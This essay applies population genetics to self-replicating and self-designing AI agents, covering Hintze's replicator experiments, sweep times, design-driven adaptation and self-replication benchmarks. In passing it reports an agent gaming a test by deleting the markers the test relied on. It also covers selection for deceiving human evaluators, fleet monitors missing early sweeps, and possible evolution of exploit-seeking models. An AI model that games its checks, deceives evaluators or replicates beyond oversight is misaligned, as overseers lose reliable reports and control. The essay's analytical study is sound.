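| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 60% | 77% | None reported |
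| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% | None reported |

At the highest rate, most populations went through a mutational meltdown as errors broke the copying program. The decline was slower at lower rates, but the share of working models still fell from about 90% to 26%, 61% and 75% in the last three rows. (Hintze stopped 18 populations early because they had become too slow to simulate.)

Accuracy stalled because few mutations were useful without doing other damage. The copying code made up about 70% of each program, and the random changes affected it along with the strategy, so a mutation that altered the program usually broke it. Selection was strong enough to dominate chance as long as most of the models worked, since a 20% advantage among 100 models gives a product $Ns$ of 20.

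Another twelve populations at the highest mutation rate stopped mutating. In each, a two-character error arose independently and disabled the instruction that altered the weights, so every later copy was exact. The error spread because a model that copies itself exactly produces no broken offspring.

Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any offspring identical to its parent, but all 80 populations under this rule died out. At the lowest mutation rate, only about three in 100 copies differ from their parent, and in roughly one generation out of 25 none would. At the highest rate, enough copies differ, but harmful errors also accumulate quickly.

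### An earlier population that kept making errors

Copying errors also became much rarer in an earlier experiment, but they never stopped. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (*PLOS Computational Biology*), Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved neural networks that copied genetic codes of 100 ones and zeros and recognised handwritten digits. Networks that recognised digits better were likely to have more offspring. Each network's code described its design, and the mistakes it made in copying that code were the mutations. Offspring learned their weights from scratch.

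Shvartzman and Ram ran three experiments with 100 networks and three with 1,000. The main experiment had 1,000 networks and lasted 6,000 generations. At an average of 17.5 minutes per generation, that is about ten weeks on eight graphics processors. In the first 15 generations, networks averaged two to seven errors per copy. By the last 500 generations, the average was as low as 0.04.

In this system, copying and digit recognition shared the same network and training, so more accurate copying meant less accurate digit recognition. One mutation in generation 805 switched a layer of the network from copying to digit recognition. Accuracy on the digits rose from 93% to 96%, but copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and the share of offspring that worked fell from 99.9% to 6%. Selection usually favoured the opposite kind of change, which slightly lowered accuracy on the digits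 but reduced copying errors. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, found a similar trade-off in a network that learned to output its own weights and classify images.

This trade-off may explain why the error rate stayed above zero, whereas Hintze's populations could switch off mutation without any disadvantage. But Shvartzman and Ram think the rate might have fallen further with more time or a longer genetic code.

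Mutations were also less often fatal than in Hintze's first lineage. Each genetic code was translated into a program by a separate network that had been trained to tolerate small errors, so many mutations changed little or nothing. Fatal mutations became even rarer as the experiment went on, which Shvartzman and Ram interpret as survival of the flattest.

Twenty-four mutations spread to the whole population, 13 of them in the first 270 generations. Eight had no effect on the program and probably hitchhiked with useful ones. Clonal interference was strong, and no complete genetic code ever took over. Hintze's 16-generation run was too short to show much clonal interference.

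### Teaching a child

A short text can't contain everything a useful language model knows. For the teaching experiment, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights whose developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model was too small to write a working inherited text, so he first trained it to recite one. The child started with random weights and learned from samples its parent had written to predict text as the parent did. It also practised the inherited text at regular intervals.

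Hintze trained children on between 25 million and 2 billion tokens. The child with the most training copied the inherited text well. Of 16 offspring texts that it wrote, 13 worked and 11 were exact copies. It did much worse at inheriting its parent's abilities, as its low score on factual questions had shown. Programming tasks gave a similar result:

| Programming tasks | Attempts the parent solved | Attempts the child solved |
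|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 39% |
| Medium | 64% | 14% |
| Hard | 34% | 0% |

Across seven standard tests, the child kept an average of 36% of its parent's lead over random guessing. It kept 78% on science questions that came with a helpful paragraph, but only 12% on a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. If every generation kept 36% of the previous one's lead, grandchildren would keep 13% of the original parent's lead and great-grandchildren less than 5%.

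Hintze produced only one grandchild of this larger model, from a text written by a child trained on 800 million tokens. The text specified only 100 million tokens of training for the grandchild, which had no working offspring. A child trained directly on the original parent's samples also failed with 100 million tokens, so the likely cause was too little training rather than an inherited error.

Training a child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on an Nvidia H200 data-centre processor, or three on an RTX 5090 consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days and give a child about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. Training a population of 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one RTX 5090.

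The two-thirds figure is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve to five times the most training Hintze tested. It matches his projection for factual questions, but his best curve for the seven standard tests levels off at about 41% of the parent's lead. A straight line fits those test results equally well, so they can't show where improvement would stop.

The estimate of four and a half years is for one card training the children one after another. A hundred cards would take about 16 days. Hintze gives a rental price of $100 to $200 for two days on an H200, which works out at $50,000 to $100,000 for a generation of 100 children. A company could afford that, but most hobbyists could not.

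### How far the results can be trusted

Hintze's evidence that selection improved copying comes from one population. The two mutations had such large effects that they probably didn't spread by luck, but one run isn't enough to tell how often such mutations appear before a population dies out. A computer fault also destroyed the offspring of 39 of the 100 founding models, which made the early population even more fragile.

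There was also no comparison run without selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included this comparison in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, where they evolved the instructions of 20 language-model agents that solved arithmetic problems and ran each condition ten times. Without selection, average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting the instructions tended to improve them by itself. In a single run, a researcher could easily mistake such a rise for the effect of selection.

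The experiment with mutated weights had far more replicates, at 400 populations, but nearly all of them used the same network and program. Protecting the copying code from mutations might work better, as it did in the block-game lineage.

In every experiment, the box also supplied the computing power, training and sampling. Hintze compares the box to the cell that a virus needs to reproduce. This is a fair reply to the objection that his models don't really reproduce themselves, but the experiments don't show whether a model could obtain what the box supplied on its own. A designer also made the ancestors and, in the population experiment, deliberately chose settings that mutations could easily improve.

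Hintze's paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and ran the experiments under his direction, and he reviewed the work.

None of the models he tested could both write a working inherited text and reproduce by teaching with little compute. The smallest that wrote one had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. He is more concerned about tiny models, and thinks someone could already evolve one to exploit a security weakness. His closest evidence is the block-game lineage, which succeeded after its designer had confined most errors to the 64 letters that mattered, and with every candidate receiving a score. Someone trying to exploit a security weakness might not have a short list of things to vary or a way to score partial progress.

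## How short must a generation be?

Population geneticists measure time in generations, which for AI agents could last minutes or months. Hintze's block-game lineage went through 107 generations in 1.25 hours, but a single child of his 600-million-weight model took about two days to train. At that pace, 107 generations would take about seven months.

### Copying a file is only one step

Generation time, the average time between the start of a parent and the start of its offspring, can be much longer than the time it takes to copy a file. A connection that carries a billion bits per second can transfer a one-terabyte file of model weights in about 2.2 hours. An agent that passes on only its notes can send them in less than a second.

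The parent must also obtain a machine for the copy, load the weights into its memory and start the program. The copy then has to gain enough resources to do the same. If a machine costs $600 up front and an agent earns $20 a day after expenses, the agent needs 30 days to save for its first copy. Doubling its income would shorten that generation by 15 days, compared with two hours for a connection ten times as fast.

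An operator who provides the machines removes this delay, but may want to see how the agents perform before choosing which to copy. A longer trial gives a more reliable ranking, but even a very noisy ranking can be worth using if it makes generations much shorter. Suppose luck accounts for nine tenths of the variation in a single day's earnings, and therefore for half of the variation in nine-day averages. If the operator copies the same fraction of agents each time, the breeder's equation gives a response per generation 2.2 times as large after a nine-day trial as after a one-day trial. But daily selection fits nine generations into the same period, so it changes the population about four times as much, as long as inherited variation lasts.

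### How long a sweep takes

Each generation, the ratio of a variant's carriers to everyone else grows by a factor of $1+s$, which is close to $e^s$ when the advantage is small. A single carrier in a population of $N$ starts at a ratio of $1/(N-1)$. When only one individual still lacks the variant, the ratio is $N-1$. It therefore has to grow by a factor of $(N-1)^2$ in between, and setting $e^{st}$ equal to this gives

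$$t = \frac{2\ln(N-1)}{s} \approx \frac{2}{s}\ln N$$

With a 10% advantage and 1,000 agents, the sweep takes about 138 generations. A variant that already makes up 1% of the population needs about 92 generations to reach 99%. (Compounding at exactly 10% per generation gives 145 and 96.)

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses the same formula to get 768 generations for a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000. A population five times as large needs 875 generations, only 14% more, because the time depends on the logarithm of population size. Halving the advantage doubles the time.

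| Advantage | Generations for a sweep among 1,000 agents | At one hour each | At one day each | At 30 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,382 | 8 weeks | 3.8 years | 113 years |
| 10% | 138 | 6 days | 4.5 months | 11 years |
| 100% | 20 | 20 hours | 20 days | 20 months |

The last row uses $\ln(1+s)$ in place of $s$, since the approximation fails for an advantage that large.

Much of a sweep is hard to detect. Among 1,000 agents, a variant with a 10% advantage takes 46 generations to grow from one copy to 9% of the population, then only 44 to go from 10% to 90%. Someone monitoring a fleet for changes in its most common behaviors could miss the first third of the sweep.

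The formula treats growth as smooth from the first copy, which *Selective sweeps for recessive alleles and for other modes of dominance* (2010) calls "a rough, but acceptable first approximation". The formula overestimates how long a successful sweep takes, because variants that escape early loss tend to have had unusually many offspring at the start. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a surviving variant grows almost as if it had started with $1/s$ copies, which is ten copies for a 10% advantage. The old variant also disappears sooner than the formula predicts, because chance quickly eliminates its last $1/s$ or so copies.

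In a model where individuals die and are replaced one at a time, Eriksson, Fernström and colleagues (2007), in *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking*, put the average length of a successful sweep at about

$$\frac{2}{s}\left(\ln(sN)+0.577\right)$$

generations, where $N$ is the number of gene copies. For the example with 1,000 agents, this gives 104 generations instead of 138. (The idealised population has less drift per generation and needs about 120.) The correction matters more when the advantage is small. With 20,000 gene copies and a 1% advantage, it reduces the estimate from 1,981 generations to 1,175.

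At one day per generation, a trait that requires ten successive sweeps of 138 generations each takes at least 3.8 years to evolve. Agents could shorten this by exchanging components, which would let sweeps overlap. In *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, Stephan (2025) models the genetic equivalent, in which two beneficial mutations that arose separately recombine and then sweep through the population together.

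### How long does an advantage last?

A variant can complete its sweep only if its advantage lasts as long as the sweep takes. What helps an AI agent reproduce depends on the available models, on prices and customers, and on the rules providers enforce. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly changes in these conditions alter the fitness of agents' traits, but there are measurements of how quickly the best model changes.

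The research organisation Epoch AI ranks language models on a Capabilities Index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

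Seven weeks is 1,176 hours. A sweep of 138 generations fits into that period only if a generation lasts less than about 8.5 hours, or 12.8 hours if the variant starts at 1% and reaches 99%. With an advantage of only 1%, a sweep from a single copy would need generations of 51 minutes or less. A variant that doubles its carriers' offspring could sweep in the same period with generations of two and a half days.

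If generations last a day, a variant that starts as one copy and has a 10% advantage reaches only about 12% of a population of 1,000 in seven weeks. If the advantage then disappears, drift determines whether the variant spreads or dies out. If the advantage reverses, so that the ratio of the variant to the rest of the population shrinks as fast as it grew, the variant is back to about one copy after another seven weeks.

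The proxy is weak, partly because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when it falls within the margin of error. Counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen some leads. A new leading model also may not affect which agents reproduce. An agent that gets paid sooner because it reminds customers on Tuesdays may keep that advantage through a dozen changes of leader. A trait that had helped agents for a year could also become useless without any new model, if a payment company blocked automated accounts overnight.

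The trend in the same index looks much steadier. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the index's top score had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Agents that have to keep up with better competitors may therefore face something more like a target that rises about two points every seven weeks than a new environment each time.

### When good and bad generations alternate

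Some advantages come and go. Suppose agents that specialise in one online marketplace leave 50% more offspring than generalists in generations when the marketplace pays well, and 40% fewer when it does not. If good and bad generations alternate, the specialists' relative fitness averages 1.05, which looks like a 5% advantage.

They nevertheless decline, because growth multiplies across generations. Over one good and one bad generation, the ratio of specialists to generalists changes by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. After 20 generations it has fallen to 35% of its starting value. What determines long-run growth is the *geometric mean* of relative fitness, the $T$th root of the product of $T$ generations' values. Here it is 0.949. For moderate swings, its logarithm is approximately

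$$\bar{s} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_s^2$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average advantage and $\sigma_s^2$ its variance. This explains why Kimura's variant with a fluctuating advantage took over so rarely. Its advantage averaged 1%, but half of its variance was 5%, so it tended to decline while it was rare.

If the marketplace changes every day, specialists decline with one-day generations but spread with 30-day generations. Over 30 days, each specialist experiences about as many good days as bad ones, and its earnings add up, so it leaves about 5% more offspring than a generalist in every generation. Specialists would also spread if they worked in many marketplaces whose good and bad days did not coincide, because the average across all of them would then stay near 1.05.

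### Keeping up with a moving target

Many traits have a best value that shifts gradually, such as the price an agent should charge. Lynch and Lande (1993) and Bürger and Lynch (1995) modelled a population in which the best value moves by a constant amount each generation. *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (Bürger and Krall, 2004) reviews the results. The population evolves toward the best value but always lags behind it. If it lags too far, its members leave too few surviving offspring to replace themselves.

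Let $L$ be the distance between the population's average and the optimum. Each generation, selection closes a fraction $f$ of that distance:

$$f = \frac{V_G}{V_G+V_S}$$

Here $V_G$ is the inherited variance of the trait, and $V_S$ is larger when selection against deviations from the optimum is weaker. If the optimum moves by $m$ per generation, the lag $L$ stops growing when selection removes as much of it each generation as the movement adds. That happens when $fL = m$, so the lag settles at $m/f$.

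Average survival falls with the lag roughly as $e^{-L^2/2V_S}$. If each agent starts $B$ copies before it stops, the population can sustain itself only while $B$ times this fraction is at least one, which requires $L$ to be no more than $\sqrt{2V_S \ln B}$. Multiplying this largest tolerable lag by $f$, which is close to $V_G/V_S$ when the inherited variance is small, gives the *critical rate* of change:

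$$m_c \approx V_G\sqrt{\frac{2\ln B}{V_S}}$$

If inherited differences in price across a fleet have a standard deviation of 50 cents, $V_G$ is 0.25. Suppose also that $V_S$ is 10 and each agent starts two copies. When the average price is $3.72 from the best price, half of the copies fail and the population only just replaces itself. The critical rate is then about nine cents per generation.

If the best price falls by $1 a month, a fleet with one-day generations has to lower its average price by about three cents per generation, and that average trails the best price by about $1.37. With 30-day generations, the best price falls by $1 per generation, and the fleet starts to shrink in the fourth generation, when the lag passes $3.72.

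Doubling the inherited variance doubles the critical rate. Extra copies help much less, because the critical rate depends on the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from two copies per agent to ten raises it only from nine cents to 17. Stronger selection also raises the critical rate if the inherited variance stays the same, but strong selection reduces that variance. In the simulations that Bürger and Krall describe, populations lasted longest when selection was strong but not extreme. Shorter generations don't change the critical rate per generation, but they let a population tolerate faster change per month.

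Any finite population eventually dies out by chance, but *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) explains that extinction comes much sooner above the critical rate. Bürger and Krall conclude that even a large population may not survive for long if the optimum moves by about 10% of the trait's standard deviation per generation. The decline can also come with little warning. At twice the critical rate, the fleet with a 50-cent inherited spread would stay at full size for about 28 generations while its lag grew.

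Small random shifts in the optimum, added to steady movement, can cut the average time to extinction by a factor of ten or more. In large sexual populations, inherited variance increases once the optimum starts to move, which helps them keep up. Asexual populations, which lack recombination, usually get no such increase. Agents that copy themselves whole would resemble asexual populations unless they exchanged components.

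When the optimum moves in cycles, more inherited variation helps only if the cycle is long enough for selection to follow. If the optimum swings back every few generations, a population that evolves toward it keeps lagging behind. Bürger and Krall note that the population then does better by staying the same, provided it can survive the bad periods.

These results assume that the population's response to selection grows in proportion to its lag behind the optimum, however large the lag becomes. If the response levels off instead, a population that falls far enough behind may never catch up, even at a rate of change that is tolerable under the formula. The model also leaves out agents that adjust their own prices during their lives. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* includes such developmental adjustment among the ways populations tolerate change, and agents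 that learn or redesign their copies could adjust much faster than selection alone allows.

### A sudden change

When a provider bans a common practice, the optimum shifts suddenly. The population then shrinks until it has adapted enough to grow again, and it may die out first. If the best price in the previous example suddenly fell by $5, each agent would initially leave about 0.57 surviving copies. Selection would take 12 generations to bring the lag below $3.72, and by then a fleet of 10,000 would have shrunk to about 380. That fleet could recover, but one that started with 100 would be down to about four agents and could easily die out by chance.

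Sudden and gradual changes can also favour different variants. *Dynamics of molecular evolution in RNA virus populations* reports an experiment in which the viruses' hosts changed either suddenly or gradually. After a sudden change, mutations with larger benefits tended to take over earlier. Under gradual change, the size of the benefit did not predict when a mutation took over. The evidence is modest (18 mutations took over in the sudden treatment and 11 in the gradual one), but it fits the idea that a large, sudden change makes large improvements possible.

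### Growth, deaths and the resource limit

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky argues that self-copying devices would run out of resources after only a few generations. One agent becomes a million in 20 doublings, which takes less than three weeks at one doubling a day. Once resources run out, a new copy can start only when an old one stops. Yudkowsky therefore thinks evolution requires a substantial fraction of the population to die repeatedly.

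He measures generations by adding up the fraction of the population that is newly created. When a population doubles and every parent survives, half of its members are new, so 20 doublings count as ten generations. His extreme example is a swarm of nanodevices that has consumed the Earth. Diamond is so stable that the devices would rarely need to rebuild anything, so less than one more generation might pass before the Sun dies.

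Selection also acts while a population is growing, even if no agents die. Suppose one type of agent doubles every 1.0 days and another every 0.9 days. After 20 days, the slower type has doubled 20 times and the faster type 22.2 times, so the ratio of faster to slower agents has risen by a factor of $2^{2.22}$, or about 4.7. Selection works the same way whether we think of it as extra deaths among the worse type or extra reproduction by the better one, according to a review essay in Inference.

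Growth alone rarely completes a sweep, though. If the faster type starts at 1% of the population, it reaches only 4.5% after those 20 days. Getting to 99% would take 119 days of uninterrupted doubling, by which time each founder of the slower type would have more than $10^{35}$ descendants. But if the faster type has a large advantage and doubles every half day, it goes from 1% to 99% in about 13 days, while the whole population grows a millionfold. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds against the slow accumulation of small improvements, but not against the kind of one-step takeover Bostrom described.

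Once the population has reached its limit, the speed of selection depends on how quickly agents are replaced. If 5% of 1,000 agents stop each day and new copies take their places, a generation lasts about 20 days, and a sweep of 138 generations takes 7.6 years. If half of them stop each day, the sweep takes nine months. Unlike diamond nanodevices, agents need electricity and usually rented machines, so one that cannot pay its bill stops running and frees its place. New data centres also make room for more copies without any agents stopping.

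The resource limit also affects whether fast copying is an advantage. Most research on beneficial mutations concerns those that increase the number of offspring, but Cui and Yuan (2018), in *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time*, calculate the probability that a mutation that shortens generation time will spread to the whole population. In the growing population, a doubling time of 0.9 days instead of 1.0 gives the faster type about an 8% advantage each time the slower type doubles. In a full population, where each agent leaves one surviving copy on average, leaving that copy sooner does not increase a lineage's numbers. Fast copying then helps only if it lets an agent fill vacant places before its competitors do.

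## What changes when agents design their successors?

Most of the calculations so far assume that new variants arise by accident. An agent that writes its successor's instructions or edits its code can instead make changes it expects to help. This directed variation relaxes most of the thresholds, because one designed change can achieve as much as many random ones.

If a trait has ten parts, each worth a 3% advantage, in a population of 100,000, random mutation needs ten sweeps of 768 generations each, plus the wait for every part to appear. If an agent designs all ten parts into one successor and their effects multiply, the successor has an advantage of about 34%, and the whole trait spreads in a single sweep of about 78 generations. The population can also be much smaller. For $N_e s$ to reach 10, a 3% advantage needs an effective population size of 333, while a 34% advantage needs only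 29. The first carrier of the full trait has nearly an even chance of escaping early loss, compared with 6% for each separate part.

Designed changes also succeed more often than random ones. *Organon* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents revise programs to raise a score. Of 100 candidate programs, 38 beat their parent, and the best score rose to 2.42 times its starting value. The first five candidates scored below the starting program, two of them after near-total rewrites. The agent in charge then required smaller edits that kept the parent's working structure, and two of the next six candidates set records. The last 23 attempts produced no new record.

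A designer can also learn to make better changes. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), coding agents that received predictions about proposed changes produced descendants that solved an average of 29.5% of the preliminary tasks in the median run, compared with 17% without the predictions.

### Who built the trait?

Design can keep a trait common with almost no help from selection. In the earlier error-threshold example, a trait with a 5% advantage and 95% copying fidelity disappeared unless agents sometimes rediscovered it. If 20% of the agents that lack the trait design it into their copies, it settles at 82% of the population. It would settle at 80% if it gave no advantage, and at 77% if its carriers had 5% fewer offspring. Finding the trait in 80% of a fleet therefore would not show that it helped agents reproduce. In the Price equation, the designers' contribution belongs to the transmission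 term.

The designer can also supply most of a trait's complexity. Choosing the best of 100 candidates adds at most 6.6 bits of information, whereas Yudkowsky thought a designed change might take a thousand.

Agents that design their successors might also choose which ones to keep. Many self-improving coding agents keep or discard new versions based on how well those versions perform on tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents could decide which changes to pass on without such tests.

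### A tree of programs

Harris represents the programs that AIs could design as an infinite tree. Each program branches to the successors it might design, and each branch has a fixed probability. Branches never rejoin, so no lineage returns to an earlier program. People control a program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants, but they do not control what it designs.

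If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, $f_n$ its fitness and $Q_{mn}$ the probability that it designs program $m$, then

$$y_m(t+1) = \sum_n Q_{mn}\, f_n\, y_n(t)$$

This equation doesn't require successors to be fitter than their parents. If every program designs a successor half as fit as itself, mean fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't stop the decline because no successor is as fit as its parent.

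Even when better designs exist, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. What matters is its *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its lineage grows per generation over the long run. If $Z_n(t)$ is the total amount of descendants that one unit of program $n$ has after $t$ generations, the exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{t\to\infty} Z_n(t)^{1/t}$$

whenever this limit exists.

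Suppose we start with one unit each of programs A and B. Program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generation | A's lineage | B's lineage | A's share | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 1.57 |
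| 10 | 3 | 256 | 1% | 1.99 |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's lineage takes over despite its slow start. Mean fitness drops at first because A's descendants are much less fit than A. Harris proves that a descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, since the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's lineage.

An operator who allocated computing power by current performance would have favoured A. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites research that found this mismatch in practice, where a coding agent's own benchmark score could diverge from its descendants' performance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system summarised in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), therefore rates each agent by its descendants' combined performance.

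Measuring how good an agent is at improving other agents can be difficult. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a test that started an AI-discovered improver and a human-engineered one from the same point and ran each three times. Their final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which the researchers called inconclusive.

### Why locked copies make fitness rise

Harris found that fitness does rise if every program has at least some minimum probability, $\eta$, of producing a *locked* copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. If the fitness that the lineage can reach also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to that limit.

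The halving example shows how this works. Start with one unit of a program with a fitness of 2, and let 10% of every unlocked program's offspring be locked copies. The other 90% are redesigned and half as fit. The first program leaves two units, of which 0.2 are locked with a fitness of 2 and 1.8 are redesigned with a fitness of 1. One generation later, the locked part has doubled to 0.4. The redesigned part has left 1.8 units, of which 0.18 are locked with a fitness of 1 and 1.62 are redesigned with a fitness of 0.5. Continuing in this way gives:

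| Generation | All programs | Locked copies of the first program | Their share | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.2 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.4 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.12 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.6 | 80% | 1.71 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 3.2 | 93% | 1.92 |

Without locking, mean fitness in generation 5 would be 0.06.

Harris's general proof compares growth rates in much the same way. For any fitness level slightly below the reachable maximum, some program exceeds that level, and its locked copies multiply at a rate above it in every generation. Programs at or below the level multiply more slowly. Unlocked programs above it might have just as many offspring, but a fraction $\eta$ of those offspring join locked lines each generation, so the unlocked population also grows more slowly. The locked lines above the chosen level therefore take over,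 however close that level is to the maximum.

Both conditions matter. Mean fitness can oscillate forever if programs merely have some chance of producing an offspring at least as fit as themselves. If fitness has no upper limit, a new design can be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber all the older locked lines, even if most of those offspring are failures.

Locking requires perfect copying in all later generations, so locked lines face no error threshold. Exact file copies meet this condition only as long as nobody edits or retrains them. Harris leaves open how much of the result holds when inheritance is less perfect. His model also excludes merging code from different lineages, which agents that exchange components could do.

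As fitness rises, AIs get better at whatever people reward with computing power. Harris considers a case where capability and deceiving human evaluators each add to an AI's fitness and are inherited independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both rise to the highest level they can reach. He suggests that automated tests could remove the selection for deceiving people, although AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests.

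### Learning that offspring inherit

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026), unlike Harris, make an assumption about how good the designs are, which lets them calculate how much time design saves after the environment changes.

In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and it is the same one for every agent. Agents that chose the other action leave no offspring. The first action succeeds with probability $p$, and each agent in a lineage chooses it with an inherited probability $f$. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time that action failed. In the long run, the fastest-growing lineage is the one whose $f$ equals $p$. *Growth regret* is the growth that any other lineage loses per generation, measured in logarithms:

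$$\mathcal{R} = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

The matching rule depends on agents sharing the same outcomes. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider an action that succeeds 80% of the time. Agents should choose it 80% of the time if they always share the same outcome, 88% if they share it in half the generations, and every time if their outcomes are independent.

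In Lo and Zhao's main example, $p$ changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 already has $f = 0.6$, while the rest still have $f = 0.4$. The majority's growth regret is 0.081, so their lineage grows about 8% less per generation than the minority's.

Under *Darwinian* adaptation, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as the suited lineage spreads. At its average rate of growth, that lineage needs about 114 generations to reach half of the population. It needs another 28 for every tenfold reduction in its initial share, so the delay has no upper limit. If no agent is suited at the start, selection alone cannot produce a suited lineage.

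*Lamarckian* adaptation, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, adds inherited learning. In each generation, the unsuited lineage closes a fixed fraction, here 10%, of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and its offspring start from there. After 22 generations, about a tenth of the original gap remains. Growth regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to about 1% of its original value.

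Under *agent-directed* adaptation, the unsuited agents also create variants of their behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half in this example. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as before. Lo and Zhao simulated all three processes 200,000 times and report the average number of generations each one took:

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
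|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

With slow inherited learning, regret can take longer to fall than with selection alone. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, reducing regret to 1% takes 223 generations, compared with 145 without learning. Slow learning improves the majority just enough that the suited lineage loses its advantage before it can take over.

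The agent-directed figures are optimistic because every variant in them helps, unlike most of the candidates in *Organon*. If only 38% of variants helped and the agents discarded the rest, the one-variant time would rise from 6.2 generations to about 11, which is still far shorter than with selection alone.

### More variants, or a better target?

The benefit of extra variants depends on how much of the gap a single variant can close. If it can close almost the whole gap, the gain in adaptation speed keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants. If it can close at most half, as in the table, the benefit soon levels off. Going from one variant to five cuts the time to 1% regret from 6.2 generations to 4.1, but twenty variants only reduce it to 3.7, and even an unlimited number would need three.

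When creating variants takes resources, an agent that minimises its total resource use should create fewer of them for harder problems. Lo and Zhao calculate the best number when each variant takes 5% as many resources as a generation's learning. It is nine if one variant can close the whole gap, five if it can close half, three if it can close a fifth, and zero if it can close only 0.5%.

All this assumes that the evaluator favours the best behaviour. Suppose it favours 0.5 when the best value is 0.6. The agents reach 0.5 quickly, and the evaluator records steady improvement, but about a quarter of the original growth regret never goes away. More variants only get them to the wrong behaviour sooner. If the target were 0.2, they would end up worse off than if they had never adapted.

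Selection can still correct the error if some agents have the right behaviour, but only slowly. At average growth rates, a suited lineage that starts at one in 10,000 needs about 460 generations to reach half of the population when the others have settled at 0.5. If they have settled at 0.55, it needs about 1,800 generations, because their error is smaller and the suited lineage has less of an advantage.

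Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code. One descendant got a perfect score on a test for whether agents made up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

### Why the models set no minimum number of agents

Neither model includes drift, so neither can give a minimum number of agents. Harris treats programs as infinitely divisible amounts, so a program with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being designed still enters the population as a tiny fraction of a unit and can eventually take over. Lo and Zhao assume lineages so large that the share of agents choosing each action exactly equals its probability, so chance affects which action succeeds but not how many agents choose it.

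With whole agents, the results can be very different. In the locking example, suppose the first program is a single agent with exactly two successors, each with a 10% chance of being locked. There is an 81% chance that neither is locked, and the population then loses the fitness of 2 for good. If the population starts with ten such agents, the chance of this loss is 12%, and with a hundred it is negligible.

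In Lo and Zhao's example, one agent in 10,000 is suited, which could mean a single individual. That individual has a 48% chance of choosing the wrong action in the first generation and leaving no offspring, in which case Darwinian adaptation can't happen. The agents that learn don't depend on that individual, but a small group of them can still die out. If ten agents still choose the first action 40% of the time, there is about a 0.4% chance in each generation that all ten choose the action that fails.

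## Do existing AI systems meet the conditions?

Agents that design their successors may adapt within a few generations, but an operator or a supporting system, like the box that ran Hintze's laboratory replicators, has to produce those generations unless the agents can reproduce without help. To do that, an agent would have to obtain a machine, install a working copy of itself there and keep that copy running.

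In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the journal *PNAS* on AI systems that can evolve. They wrote that known agents could not fully replicate themselves, according to The Brighter Side of News' summary, *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The summary also mentions RepliBench, a 2025 platform for testing whether an AI can deploy itself, acquire resources, write code that spreads or build variants of a model. An agent can do most of the steps in reproduction well and still leave few offspring. For example, if reproduction takes five independent steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of attempts produce a copy.

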